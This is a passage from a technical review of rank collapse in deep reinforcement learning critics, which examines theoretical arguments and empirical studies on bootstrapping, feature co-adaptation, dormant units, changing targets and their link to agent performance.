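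3. The new predictions are Ay, where A = K(cI + K)⁻¹ and K is the matrix of similarities between inputs. Every eigenvalue of A lies between 0 and 1, so A shrinks each component of the targets by some factor.
4. After k rounds, the predictions are therefore AMₖr, where Mₖ = I + S + S² + … + Sᵏ⁻¹ and S = γPA.
5. Assume that S is normal, which means that it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors (with complex entries, if necessary). Each eigenvalue λ of S then gives Mₖ a singular value of |1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵏ⁻¹|.
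6. If all the eigenvalues of S are real and none is negative, this sum grows by a larger factor in each round for a large λ than for a small one. The singular values of Mₖ spread apart, so its threshold rank can fall but never rise.

Suppose S has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1.

| Rounds | Larger singular value of Mₖ | Smaller one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.11 | 2.44 |
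| 10 | 6.51 | 1.11 | 5.86 |
| Limit | 10 | 1.11 | 9 |

The stable rank falls from 2 to 1.01, but the threshold rank remains 2 because the smaller singular value still makes up 10% of the total.

The conclusion is weaker if some eigenvalues are negative or complex. The singular values can then move closer together in some rounds, and the theorem guarantees a decline only along an infinite subsequence of rounds. If S is not normal, Kumar and colleagues have a similar result for a rank computed from the sizes of the eigenvalues.

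The published theorem also states that the ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger is never greater for Mₖ than for S. The example contradicts this, since after two rounds the ratio is 0.58 for Mₖ and 0.11 for S. The error doesn't affect the spreading of the singular values, which the conclusion about rank depends on.

More seriously, the spreading may not amount to a collapse. With c = 0, the critic fits every target exactly, A is the identity, and Mₖ approaches the successor matrix. After one round, the critic has learned only immediate rewards, so M₁ is the identity matrix, which has the flattest possible spectrum. In the two rooms, its four singular values are all 1. As the critic correctly takes later rewards into account, the singular values approach 100, 9.2, 2 and 1, and the effective rank falls from 4 to 1.52 without any approximation error. Much of what the theorem describes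 is therefore just Mₖ approaching the true solution, which has a steep spectrum.

The shrinkage in step 2 can make the final spectrum flatter than the true one. Suppose A multiplies every component by 0.9. All the conditions in the argument still hold, but the singular values of the complete map from rewards to predictions, AMₖ, approach 8.3, 4.5, 1.6 and 0.9. Their effective rank is 3.0, twice that of the exact solution. Bootstrapping repeats the shrinkage every round, and the constant component shrinks most because its value depends on rewards many rounds away.

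A different A can produce a real loss. Suppose A leaves the constant and room components unchanged but halves the differences between cells. One regularized fit to the true values would reduce the singular value for the difference between the left room's cells from 2 to 1.0, while repeated bootstrapping would reduce it to 0.66. Bootstrapping can therefore strengthen a network's bias against fine distinctions, but whether it does depends on the kind of bias, and the theorem does not show which kind a deep network has.

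Detecting a collapse beyond what the environment requires would require comparing the critic's spectrum with the true one. This is possible in small environments, where Azad and colleagues calculated the stable rank and a normalized entropy from the exact successor matrix. But a critic's features differ from its map from rewards to values. The first proof concerns a kernel machine, whose features are fixed, so it cannot show that features lose rank. Because S cannot be computed for a real network, Kumar and colleagues treat Φ as its practical counterpart, and they rely on the second proof for the features themselves.

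### The deep linear argument

The second proof uses a linear network with at least three layers, so the layers before the readout multiply into a single matrix F that maps inputs to features. If the inputs have high enough rank, the features have the same rank as F. The proof also assumes very small gradient steps and "balanced" layers, meaning that consecutive layers before the readout have the same singular values. The readout is exempt because balancing it too would force the features to have rank one from the start.

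With N layers in total, each singular value σ of F changes at a rate proportional to

g × σ^(2 − 2/(N − 1)),

where g measures how strongly the loss pushes F along that singular direction. With five layers, the power is 3/2. If g is positive and equal for two singular values of 4 and 1, the first grows eight times as fast as the second and the ratio between them widens. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the effective rank falls as the critic fits each set of targets.

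The equation alone doesn't establish this conclusion. With three layers, the power is 1, so equal pushes make both singular values grow by the same percentage and leave their ratio unchanged. If g is negative, a deeper network shrinks the larger singular value faster, so the ratio falls. The effective rank falls only if the loss favors the directions that are already strong, or at least doesn't oppose them too much. In experiments with real critics on Atari, larger singular values did grow disproportionately, which is empirical support for the conclusion but not a derivation of it.

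The next step introduces an explicit preference for low rank. Kumar and colleagues assume that, at the end of each round, the critic minimizes

‖predictions − targets‖² + λₖ × srank(F), with λₖ > 0.

The paper describes the rank penalty as a simplification, because the true form of gradient descent's preference is unknown. Its justification is that the rank falls within a round when training lasts long enough, so a penalty can represent the result. But this assumes that the rank falls in every round, which is part of what the proof was meant to establish.

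Suppose the penalty applies, there is no reward, and each target equals the previous prediction. The network could keep its old weights, which would give no error and leave the rank unchanged. A solution with some error can be better only if its rank is lower. So if any error remains, the rank must have fallen, and the next round starts from this lower rank.

Real targets also include rewards and transitions, which may require new directions. The proof assumes that the network can represent the new targets exactly and that doing so raises the rank by at most cₖ. Kumar and colleagues then obtain the bound

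new rank ≤ old rank + cₖ − (remaining error)/λₖ.

For example, if the old rank is 10, the new targets need one more direction, and the error term is 2, the new rank is at most 9. If the new targets needed three more directions, the bound would be 11, so the rank would not have to fall. The assumptions put no general limit on cₖ. The researchers estimated the contribution of the transitions, leaving out rewards, in two pairs of runs on the Atari game Seaquest. It was generally negative in one pair and small or positive in the other.

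The bound gives a definite result near the end of learning, when the new targets almost equal the old predictions. Small enough changes do not raise the threshold rank, so cₖ is zero and any remaining error implies that the rank falls. If the critic fits its targets perfectly, the bound no longer implies a fall.

The argument gives a reason why bootstrapping might differ from Monte Carlo regression. With fixed targets, the penalized problem is the same in every round, so a bias toward low rank has no new targets to act on. With bootstrapping, each compressed set of predictions helps define the next targets. The loss of rank could plausibly compound over rounds, but only if the critic is already biased toward low rank.

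### Compression, lost distinctions and low-rank Q-values

A critic with a higher rank is not necessarily better, and sometimes a low rank is all a task requires. In the two rooms with a reward in the first cell, a single feature equal to the values (28.3, 26.3, 22.7 and 22.7) predicts them perfectly with a rank of one. A critic with one constant feature and one feature for the current room has rank two, but it must predict the same value for both cells of the left room. Its best prediction for both is 27.3, so it loses the difference between them, which the agent may need.

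The size of a direction also doesn't show how much it matters. In the successor matrix for the two rooms, the difference between the left room's cells contributes less than 2% of the sum of the singular values, but a readout can still use that direction by giving it a large weight.

A low-rank matrix of Q-values is different from a low-rank feature matrix Φ. The Q-value matrix has one row per state and one column per action, so its rank cannot exceed the number of actions. For a DQN with 18 actions, this limit is 18 even if all 512 features are independent. Kumar and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Yang and colleagues (2019), who found that low-rank matrices of optimal Q-values were preferable. The two results do not conflict, because the first is about Φ and the second is about Φ multiplied by the readout weights. Low-rank features force the Q-value matrix to have low rank,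 but it can also have low rank when the features do not.

Fitting a new linear readout to the correct values tests whether a critic's features have lost a distinction it needs. Kumar and colleagues did this in the gridworld, where they could compute the optimal values exactly. As the rank fell, the error of the best linear readout rose steadily, and by the end of training the features had lost distinctions needed to represent the optimal values. In the version with a separate input for each cell, the rank fell much less and the error went down during training. On Atari, the optimal values are unknown, so they measured the error on the critic's own targets instead. This error often rose as the rank fell, but those targets can themselves be wrong, so it is weaker evidence that the features had lost anything the agent needed.

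## Other causes of rank loss in critics

Kumar and colleagues linked rank loss to bootstrapping in control experiments, but bootstrapping changes several things at once. It keeps the targets changing and often bases them on actions that never occur in the data. Networks trained without bootstrapping can lose rank too. Researchers have proposed four other kinds of cause, which can all operate in the same critic: growing similarity between consecutive features, changing targets, units that stop responding, and shifts in the data and the policy.

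### Feature co-adaptation

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *DR3*, tracked the dot product φ(s, a)·φ(s′, a′) between the features of consecutive state-action pairs and called its growth during training feature co-adaptation. In the extreme case, the features of all pairs along a trajectory point in the same direction, so the feature matrix has rank one.

Their explanation starts from the fact that many different weight settings can give a large network zero TD error on a fixed dataset. Noise in the updates can move the weights from one such setting to another. For transition i, let Qᵢ and Qᵢ′ be the predictions for the current and next state-action pairs, and let gᵢ and gᵢ′ be their gradients with respect to the weights.

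1. The TD error is eᵢ = Qᵢ − rᵢ − γQᵢ′, and each update moves the weights by −η Σ eᵢgᵢ, where η is the learning rate. When all the errors are zero, the weights stay put.
2. Noise shifts the weights by a small random vector ν. The error becomes about (gᵢ − γgᵢ′)·ν, and the gradient becomes gᵢ + Hᵢν, where Hᵢ contains the second derivatives of Qᵢ.
3. Multiply the two. The part with one factor of ν averages to zero, but the part with two factors does not. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the average is proportional to Σ Hᵢ(gᵢ − γgᵢ′).
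4. This is the gradient of R = Σ (½‖gᵢ‖² − γgᵢ·gᵢ′) when gᵢ′ is treated as a constant. The weights therefore drift as if training were also minimizing R.

The expansion has one more term with two factors of ν, but that term moves the weights only along the gradients gᵢ, and ordinary TD updates pull the weights back in those directions.

Supervised regression with noisy labels produces only the term ½‖gᵢ‖², which favors small gradients. TD learning adds the term −γgᵢ·gᵢ′. The gradient of a prediction with respect to the last-layer weights is the feature vector, so the added term favors large dot products between consecutive features. The published formula omits the ½, which doesn't affect the conclusion.

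The effect should be stronger when the next pair never occurs in the data as a current pair, because it then lacks the ½‖g‖² term that keeps the gradients of current pairs small.

The theorem applies only near weight settings that fit every target exactly, and it requires several matrices to be closely aligned. It also doesn't imply that the gradient dot products grow without limit, because it assumes that ordinary TD learning is stable, which keeps Σ gᵢ·gᵢ′ at or below Σ‖gᵢ‖²/γ. With γ = 0.99, the sum of the dot products can exceed the sum of the squared gradient lengths by only about 1%, so the dot products can keep rising only if the gradients also get longer.

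To test the idea, Kumar and colleagues trained critics offline on a random 1% of a DQN agent's stored experience from two Atari games. They compared four training rules.

| Training rule | Next action used in the target | Dot products |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo regression | none | low and stable |
| Offline SARSA | the action recorded in the data | low and stable |
| TD learning | actions drawn from the policy that produced the data | kept rising |
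| Q-learning | the action with the highest prediction | kept rising |

Offline SARSA also bootstraps but did not show co-adaptation, so bootstrapping alone did not produce it. SARSA and TD learning estimate the same values, but TD learning can use next actions that the data-collecting policy might have chosen but that are missing from the data. The result fits the theory well, but the comparison tracked only dot products and average predictions, so it doesn't show whether the SARSA critic also kept its rank.

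If we multiply all features by 10 and divide the readout weights by 10, the dot products between features grow a hundredfold, but the predictions and every relative measure of rank stay the same. In experiments on the robot task Hopper, the dot products rose even though the angle between consecutive feature vectors widened, so the vectors must have grown longer.

DR3 is also the name of a regularizer that adds a multiple of Σ φ(s, a)·φ(s′, a′) to the training loss. The table gives scores on 17 Atari games, averaged over all of training. REM is an offline method that trains many Q-value readouts on shared features.

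| Data from DQN's stored experience | CQL | CQL with DR3 | REM | REM with DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| Random 5% | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
| First 10% | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

The researchers trained CQL on six maze tasks with a simulated ant, using three random seeds. They trained it for 2 million steps, twice as many as in earlier work, and tripled the learning rate. In the two largest mazes, CQL scored 3.3 and 1.3 without DR3, and 28.0 and 25.7 with DR3. DR3 lowered the score slightly in one of the smaller mazes.

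DR3 also kept the rank of CQL's and DQN's features from collapsing on Atari, although it doesn't directly reward a high rank. This is the best evidence that co-adaptation contributes to rank loss. REM's features, however, had both a high rank and large dot products, and DR3 lowered their rank while raising the scores. Co-adaptation therefore doesn't always reduce rank. A critic that lost rank while its dot products stayed small would show that rank loss doesn't require co-adaptation.

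### Changing targets

Whenever a critic's predictions or its agent's policy change, the critic has a new function to fit. Weights trained to fit the old function may be a poor starting point for fitting the new one. For example, the network may have given two states nearly the same features because their old targets were similar, and it must then separate those features when the new targets differ.

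In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) measure how hard it is for a network to fit new targets. They take a network at some point in its training, draw a random target function, and train the network on it for a fixed number of steps. The network's target-fitting capacity is the average squared error that remains, taken over inputs and many target functions, so a larger number means less capacity. Capacity loss is a rise in this error over the course of the network's original training.

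In one test, researchers trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The labels were the outputs of a randomly initialized network, which they replaced 30 times. Smaller networks fitted each new set of labels less well than the one before. Networks with about a million parameters improved from one set to the next, although some of the larger networks also got worse at fitting new labels when the labels varied more irregularly. In this test, changing the targets was harmful only when the task was hard for the network's size.

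Lyle and colleagues tested networks saved while training DQN, Rainbow and QR-DQN (an agent that predicts many quantiles of the return) on Atari. In most games, the networks saved later in training were modestly worse at fitting random targets.

In four games examined closely, rank fell consistently only when rewards were sparse, while capacity also declined in games with frequent rewards. A network can thus become harder to train without losing rank. Results for all 57 games, given in an appendix, show that Rainbow's rank fell in most of them after the first 10 million frames.

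Sparse rewards can also cause rank loss, because the targets carry too little information rather than because they move. An agent that has never seen a reward has the same correct target, zero, in every state and at every step. Lyle and colleagues explain the collapse in sparse-reward games with the model of many fixed random readouts described earlier, in which TD learning shrinks the features to zero. In the two-room example with γ = 0.99, suppose the features start as four perpendicular directions of equal size. At t = 10, the four singular values have shrunk to about 0.90, 0.34, 0.006 and 0.00005 of their original size, and the entropy-based effective rank has fallen from 4 to 1.85. The effective rank then approaches 1, while a count of singular values above an absolute threshold eventually reaches 0. This shrinkage may explain why QR-DQN collapsed the most, since its many readouts were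 all learning to predict zero.

In *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of changing targets by testing it outside reinforcement learning. They trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, one with fixed labels and one whose labels they shuffled every 20 passes through the data. With fixed labels, the effective rank rose and few units were inactive, but with shuffled labels the rank fell and more units became inactive. The results are averages over three random seeds.

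The experiment with shuffled labels shows that changing targets can lower rank without rewards, policies or bootstrapping. According to the paper's formula, each shuffle reassigns the names of the ten classes, so features that separated the classes before would still separate them afterwards, and only the readout would have to change. The network lost rank even though the task required no new distinctions. However, a critic's targets usually change gradually rather than abruptly, so the experiment doesn't show how much rank a critic would lose this way.

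In a repeat of the test, the network had a layer that divides the features into groups and makes each group sum to one. The labels changed just as often, but the network lost less rank and had fewer inactive units. The damage therefore depends on the architecture as well as the targets.

Several results suggest that changing targets don't fully explain rank loss. In the gridworld control, the critic learned the exact values of a policy that kept changing, and its rank did not fall significantly. The effective rank of Gowda and Mittal's successful classifier fell even though its labels were fixed. Updating the targets less often also didn't prevent co-adaptation. In a 256-cell gridworld, Kumar and colleagues found that dot products fell when they refreshed the target network every 10 steps instead of every 5, but rose rapidly when they waited 50 steps or more.

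### Inactive units

If an update makes a rectifier unit's input negative in every state, the unit always outputs zero and its own weights stop receiving a gradient, so it may never recover. The more such units a layer has, the fewer directions its features can span.

*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) scores each unit by dividing its average absolute output by the average for all units in its layer. A unit is τ-dormant if its score is at most τ, so with τ = 0, only units that always output zero are dormant.

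The share of dormant units in DQN networks rose steadily during training, and faster with more gradient steps per environment step. It also rose in offline training, where the data never change. When fixed random targets replaced the bootstrapped ones, the number of dormant units fell instead. In an earlier version of the shuffled-label experiment, the number jumped each time the labels changed. Dormancy is therefore partly a way that changing targets cause rank loss, rather than an entirely separate cause.

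Dormant units sometimes keep accumulating after the targets stop changing. Sokar and colleagues took a DQN network with many dormant units and trained it to copy a good agent's fixed network. The DQN network's performance got worse as training continued, and more of its units became dormant. A freshly initialized network improved steadily on the same task.

If a last hidden layer has 512 units and 448 of them always output zero, the rank of its features is at most 64. Inactivity and low rank can nevertheless come apart in both directions:

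- All 512 units could respond in the same way to every state. None would be dormant, but the rank would be one.
- The 64 remaining units could each respond to a different group of states. Then 87.5% of the layer would be dormant, but its effective rank could be 64, which is within the range of 20 to 100 in which many of the offline Atari critics ended.

With a threshold above zero, a dormant unit can be essential. Suppose nine units output 1 in both the hall and the room, and a tenth outputs 0 in the hall and 0.1 in the room. The tenth unit's average output is 0.05, compared with 0.905 for the whole layer, so its score is about 0.06 and it counts as dormant at τ = 0.1. Yet it is the only unit that distinguishes the two states, and with a readout weight of 10, it lets the critic predict the correct values (1, 2).

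This matters for ReDo, a method proposed by Sokar and colleagues that regularly gives each dormant unit new random input weights and sets its output weights to zero. In the example, the critic would then predict 1 for both states until it learned the difference again. On 17 Atari games, the benefits evidently outweighed such losses. DQN's scores collapsed when it took more gradient steps per environment step, but with ReDo at τ = 0.1, they improved.

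If a layer lost rank while all its units stayed active, that would be evidence against inactivity as the cause. Smooth activation functions nearly allow this test, because their units rarely output exactly zero. *No Representation, No Trust* reports falling rank in policy networks with tanh units on three of four robot tasks. These units can still saturate, meaning they output nearly the same value in every state, so the result rules out only units stuck at zero as the cause.

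### The data and the policy

An agent's policy determines which states it sees. If the policy gets worse, the agent may visit fewer kinds of states and find fewer rewards, and either change could lower the rank of its critic's features. The rank loss would then be a result of the worse policy rather than its cause.

*No Representation, No Trust* examines this possibility with PPO, an algorithm that collects a batch of experience with its current policy, trains on it for several passes, and discards it. The experiments cover six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, with five random seeds for each setting. In the main experiments, the actor and the critic are separate networks.

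Most of the reported rank measurements are of the actor, not the critic. The actor's rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight combinations of robot task and activation function (ReLU or tanh). More passes through each batch sped up the decline. In some runs, nearly all the units in the actor's last hidden layer became inactive. Its action probabilities then depended only on the output layer's biases, so they were almost uniform and the same in every state.

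In the game Phoenix, the critic's rank was still high when the actor collapsed, so a collapse of the critic's features cannot have caused that failure. In most environments, the critic lost rank only after the agent had begun to play worse and rewards had become rarer. In Gravitar, where rewards are sparse from the start, the critic's rank collapsed before the actor's.

This order of events is the best evidence that a failing policy can reduce a critic's rank. It doesn't show whether the features became worse, because the rank measurements used states from the current policy. A narrower mix of states can lower the measured rank even if the features stay the same. Measuring the rank of every saved network on one fixed, varied set of states would separate the two effects.

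The original controls found rank loss in offline policy evaluation on Atari, where the policy and data are fixed, which counts against this explanation. Lyle and colleagues add that an improving agent presumably sees a wider variety of states, which should raise the rank of unchanged features. Yet the rank of Rainbow's features fell in most Atari games.

### What remains specific to bootstrapping

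Low or falling rank alone does not show that a critic was trained by bootstrapping. PPO's actors and the classifier with shuffled labels also lost rank, though neither learned to predict its own future outputs. Offline SARSA bootstrapped without co-adaptation, and a large offline study discussed in the next section disputes that bootstrapping is enough to cause collapse.

The original comparison between Monte Carlo and bootstrapped targets for a fixed policy doesn't separate the effect of bootstrapping from the effect of changing targets, because the bootstrapped targets change during training while the Monte Carlo targets stay fixed.

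The control that started each round of fitting with a new network is more informative, because the network could not inherit inactive units or weights adapted to old targets, and the targets stayed fixed throughout each round. The rank still fell, so something in the targets must have contributed. Based on the kernel argument, repeated fitting may remove fine distinctions from the targets, or the targets may approach the correct values, which have a steep spectrum anyway. This control was run only in a gridworld, so it is unclear how much either process matters in larger tasks.

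Training two critics on Atari could test this. The first would train normally while the experimenter recorded its batches and targets. The second would train on the same batches and targets in the same order, but from different random initial weights, because with the same weights it would reproduce the first critic. The targets would change equally for both, but only the first critic's errors would affect its own targets. If both lost the same amount of rank, changing targets would be enough to explain the loss. If the second lost less, the difference would measure the effect of a critic learning from its own predictions. The theory behind DR3 also predicts a difference in dot products, because the term −γgᵢ·gᵢ′ arises only when a network's own predictions appear in its targets.

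## Whether low feature rank harms a critic

The case against low rank is an argument in three steps:

1. Continued training lowers the rank of a critic's features.
2. The lost directions include distinctions between states that the critic needs to predict values.
3. With worse value predictions, the agent chooses worse actions.

The first step holds for offline critics and for DQN-style agents on Atari, but less reliably elsewhere. The second step depends on which directions disappear as well as how many. The best direct evidence for it is still a gridworld experiment by Kumar and colleagues, who found that collapsed features could no longer fit the optimal values. The third step can fail too, because choosing the best action doesn't require the exact value of each action.

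The hall and the room show how the third step can hold or fail. Suppose a DQN-style critic has only one feature left, a constant, so it must predict the same action values in both places. With γ = ½, the optimal action values in the hall are ½ for staying and 1 for moving. In the room, they are 2 for staying and 1½ for moving. The critic's best fit is the average across the two places, which is 1¼ for both actions, so the agent has no reason to leave the hall or to stay in the room.

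Adding a bonus of 1 for every move makes moving the best action everywhere. Moving is then worth 2⅔ in the hall and 3⅓ in the room, while staying is worth 1⅓ and 2⅔. The critic's best fit is 3 for moving and 2 for staying. All four predictions are wrong, but they rank moving above staying, so the agent always chooses the best action.

### Correlations between rank and performance

Kumar and colleagues found that returns generally fell as rank fell. In offline DQN, the collapse in rank usually began near the point where returns peaked. The exceptions fit the same pattern, since agents that took many gradient steps performed well on the three robot tasks where extra steps raised the rank.

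Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, tested whether this association holds across a wider range of agents. They used the same threshold rank and trained on stored data from bsuite (a set of small diagnostic tasks), Atari, and SeekAvoid (a DeepMind Lab level that requires memory). The SeekAvoid data came from a well-trained agent with different amounts of random noise added to its actions.

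Most of the experiments used offline DQN on Atari, in four groups of runs.

| Batch size | Gradient steps | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 million | 4 learning rates |
| 32 | 100 million | 3 learning rates |
| 256 | 20 million | 12 learning rates, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² |
| 256 | 20 million | 128 settings of activation function, dataset size, auxiliary loss and so on |

In a comparison limited to one algorithm, batches of 32 and a few learning rates, agents with higher feature rank earned higher returns. When the researchers added other models and more settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some low-rank agents did as well as the best agents in the first comparison, and some high-rank agents did badly. A broad comparison on DeepMind Lab also showed no correlation.

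Pooling different types of network can hide an association that exists within one type. Gulcehre and colleagues checked for this and found no consistent sign of it, but one of their tables suggests it happened in the game Asterix. They trained 256 configurations on two games for 2 million steps and compared the normalized scores of high-rank and low-rank runs. The table gives the average score advantage of the quarter of runs with the highest rank, with 95% confidence intervals.

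| Game | ReLU networks | tanh networks | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 0.112 ± 0.040 | −0.005 ± 0.006 | 0.005 ± 0.019 |
| Gravitar | 1.105 ± 0.256 | 0.242 ± 0.167 | 0.496 ± 0.141 |

On Asterix, ReLU networks with high feature rank tended to score better, but this advantage nearly vanished in the combined data. On Gravitar, where rewards are sparse, the advantage was much larger and remained in the combined data.

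Gulcehre and colleagues call these numbers average treatment effects, but they sorted finished runs by rank rather than assigning ranks to networks. They acknowledge that other factors could have affected both the rank and the score.

### Three phases of offline training

In offline DQN with ReLU units, Gulcehre and colleagues distinguish three phases:

1. The rank falls within a handful of updates, sometimes to a single digit, and then slowly starts to rise. The agent learns simple behaviors that earn little reward. This early fall doesn't make it perform worse.
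2. The rank rises further and levels off, while the agent learns behaviors that earn high returns.
3. The rank falls again, often to 1, and returns often collapse with it.

Some runs never reach the later phases. On Ice Hockey, where the stored data were mostly random play, the agent stayed in the first phase. Agents trained on only 5% of an Atari dataset also stayed there. On Ms. Pac-Man, the agent went through all three phases.

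The learning rate affects how soon each phase begins. Among the 12 learning rates, rank was low at both ends of the range and highest in the middle. Agents at the low end were still in the first phase, while those at the high end had already reached the third. Between 1 million and 20 million steps, the peak in rank moved towards lower learning rates as the agents with higher rates broke down.

A critic with low feature rank at a single point in training may therefore have broken down or barely started learning. The correlation between rank and return also depends on when training stops, since that determines how many runs are in each phase.

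Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the third phase begins when the critic's targets rely on predictions for actions missing from the data. As evidence, they report that rank correlated well with the error in the critic's values. This correlation fits the second step of the argument, but it could also arise because errors in the targets damage both the features and the predictions.

### Activation functions, learning rates and dead units

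Gulcehre and colleagues changed one setting at a time to see what determines rank. Their baseline was a ReLU network trained on the full Asterix dataset with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴.

| Change | Effect on final rank |
|---|---|
| tanh instead of ReLU | +67.0 ± 7.1 |
| Learning rate ten times lower | −54.2 ± 7.5 |
| Target network refreshed every 200 steps, not every 2,500 | −15.2 ± 8.2 |
| An added loss that favors flat regions of the loss surface | −10.1 ± 8.3 |
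| Gravitar instead of Asterix | −9.4 ± 8.3 |
| CURL, an auxiliary loss, at a low weight | +8.1 ± 8.3 |
| 5% of the data | +5.1 ± 8.3 |

These experiments changed the settings rather than the rank directly. Switching to tanh raised the rank more than any other change, but performance did not improve to match. On SeekAvoid, recurrent networks with tanh units showed no harmful collapse, but the rank fell to a small value when the researchers put ReLU units into the recurrent layer or replaced it with a feed-forward ReLU network.

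Dead units, which output zero for every input, explain much of this difference. Higher learning rates produced more dead units, and rank at the end of training closely tracked the number of dead units. Dead units lower the rank, but they also stop learning, which can itself harm a critic. Low rank and poor returns may therefore have a common cause in the third phase. Dead units don't explain the low rank in the first phase, when few units are dead.

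Gulcehre and colleagues concluded from the same experiments that bootstrapping alone does not explain rank collapse. The tanh networks on SeekAvoid bootstrapped without collapsing. Behavior cloning, which is supervised learning of the actions in a dataset and uses no bootstrapping, also produced dead units and low rank at high learning rates. However, networks trained by TD collapsed at lower learning rates than those trained by behavior cloning. This fits the earlier comparison with Monte Carlo targets if bootstrapping makes collapse more likely in networks that are already prone to it.

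With default settings, cloning had a much higher feature rank than DQN but earned lower returns. DQN also kept more of its score when the researchers shifted or rescaled the images in six games. This is weak evidence about the effect of rank, because a cloned policy is limited by the quality of the play it copies.

A more informative comparison used pairs of agents. One agent played Atari and learned as usual, while a second, passive agent with different initial weights trained on the same batches in the same order. The passive agent ended with a lower rank and usually much lower returns. Gulcehre and colleagues judged the gap in rank too small to explain how badly the passive agent played.

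In another version, the passive agent started as a copy of a trained agent. The trained agent then stopped learning but kept supplying data. When the copy continued with Q-learning, its rank levelled off while its returns collapsed. When it trained on Monte Carlo returns, its rank rose, but its returns still fell, though less severely in most games. An agent can therefore fail badly without further loss of rank.

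### Penalizing uneven singular values

Kumar and colleagues tried to prevent rank collapse by adding the penalty

0.001 × (σ_max² − σ_min²)

to the TD loss, where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values of the features in each training batch. The penalty is zero when all the singular values are equal. It prevented the collapse in the gridworld and generally raised the rank in offline Atari training.

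| Agent | Training | Games improved | Median change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | offline, 5% of the data | 16 of 16 | +74.5% |
| CQL | offline, 5% of the data | 11 of 16 | +14.1% |
| Rainbow | online, 4 gradient steps per environment step | 12 of 16 | +20.6% |
| DQN | online, with extra gradient steps | not given | −11.5% |

The offline DQN result is impressive, but the penalty can help without raising the rank, because shrinking all the features also lowers the penalty. Suppose the features have singular values 4 and 1, so the penalty σ_max² − σ_min² is 15. Raising the smaller value to 2 makes the features more balanced and lowers the penalty to 12. Halving all the original features instead lowers it to 3.75 without changing the relative rank, and doubling the readout weights can keep the predictions the same.

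Apart from any change in rank, shrinking the features changes how fast the readout learns, and halving them cuts the dot products between consecutive features to a quarter. The DR3 regularizer also reduces those dot products, and it improved REM's scores while lowering REM's feature rank. The gains from the singular-value penalty could therefore come from higher rank, smaller features, less co-adaptation or a mixture of these.

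The penalty made online DQN perform worse, so it is not a general remedy. Kumar and colleagues write that it addresses a symptom rather than the root cause. They also point out that agents with the penalty did poorly on Pong, where it failed to raise the rank. We'd expect this if rank matters, but it is only one game.

Gulcehre and colleagues tried a different loss, CURL, which trains a network to give an image and a randomly altered copy of it similar features, while keeping them distinct from those of other images. With a weight near 1, CURL prevented the rank collapse in Atari but lowered returns. With moderate weights, neither rank nor performance changed much. At the high weight, the auxiliary task may have outweighed value prediction in training. The result shows that a high rank is not enough for good performance, but it doesn't show that losing rank is harmless.

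### Collapse without value divergence

Bu and colleagues separated rank collapse from another failure, in which the critic's predictions grow without limit. They trained soft actor-critic agents on five simulated robot tasks, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 gradient updates per environment step. As a stress test, they gave the critics two hidden layers of 2,048 units and no normalization.

A guard stopped any run in which the critic's loss exceeded 10⁸, the average size of its predictions exceeded 10⁶, or either value became non-finite. The main grid had 234 runs of up to 30,000 steps each, and the guard stopped 30 of them.

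Bu and colleagues call a combination of task and update rate collapsed if the median run ends with less than 60% of its peak rank and more than half of its units dormant. HalfCheetah met this definition at all four update rates, with over three quarters of the critics' units dormant, but the guard stopped none of the runs. At 16 updates per step, the agents' returns were still rising at 60,000 steps. On Walker2d at the same update rate, the critics' predictions grew until the guard stopped the runs.

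The paper's title calls rank collapse "recoverable", meaning that the agent keeps improving after the collapse, not that the rank returns. The collapse may still have hurt performance. When the researchers periodically reset the HalfCheetah critic, the agent finished with a higher return in all six paired comparisons. But a reset changes much more than rank, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of low rank.

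Part of the measured collapse happens when a random network first starts to learn, and this drop resembles the harmless first phase in offline DQN. A drop after learning had begun was a worse sign. The table shows how well three measurements at step 15,000 predicted whether the guard would stop a run by step 80,000, in runs with 4 updates per step. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Measurement at step 15,000 | Walker2d | Ant |
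|---|---|---|
| Growth in the size of the predictions | 0.780 | 0.978 |
| Fall in rank since learning began | 0.792 | 0.935 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.381 | 0.372 |

The later fall in rank predicted failure about as well as the growing predictions did, but it doesn't seem to have come first. In 24 stopped runs that were measured more often, the predictions began to grow unusually fast before the guard intervened. Rank moved away from its earlier level in 14 of these runs, a median of 500 steps after the fast growth began. The measurements were 500 steps apart, so this order is somewhat uncertain.

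Bu and colleagues also trained 32 pairs of Walker2d agents with and without layer normalization, which rescales the activity in each hidden layer of the critic. The guard stopped 17 of the runs without normalization and none of the runs with it. Normalization also made the features healthier by the usual measures, keeping the rank high and leaving almost no units dormant. But in the 15 pairs where neither run was stopped, the median return near the end was 84.8 with normalization and 251.7 without it.

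The evidence that collapse is survivable covers only short runs. When the researchers extended one HalfCheetah run to 200,000 steps, its average prediction grew past 1,000, and its final return was less than half of its best. Network size also matters. With 256 units per layer and smaller batches, the guard stopped none of 24 Walker2d runs at 16 updates per step.

### Narrow data as a common cause

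An agent that starts repeating itself collects less varied data, which can lower both the critic's rank and the agent's returns. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this in agents that first trained on stored data, then learned online after those data were discarded. Each agent included a model of which actions are plausible. If that model kept imitating the agent's own recent actions, the agent's behavior soon became repetitive.

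The critic's rank then fell, and the gap between its predictions for high-return and low-return trajectories shrank. When the researchers froze the model of plausible actions, the agent kept exploring, and the critic maintained its rank and still distinguished good trajectories from bad ones.

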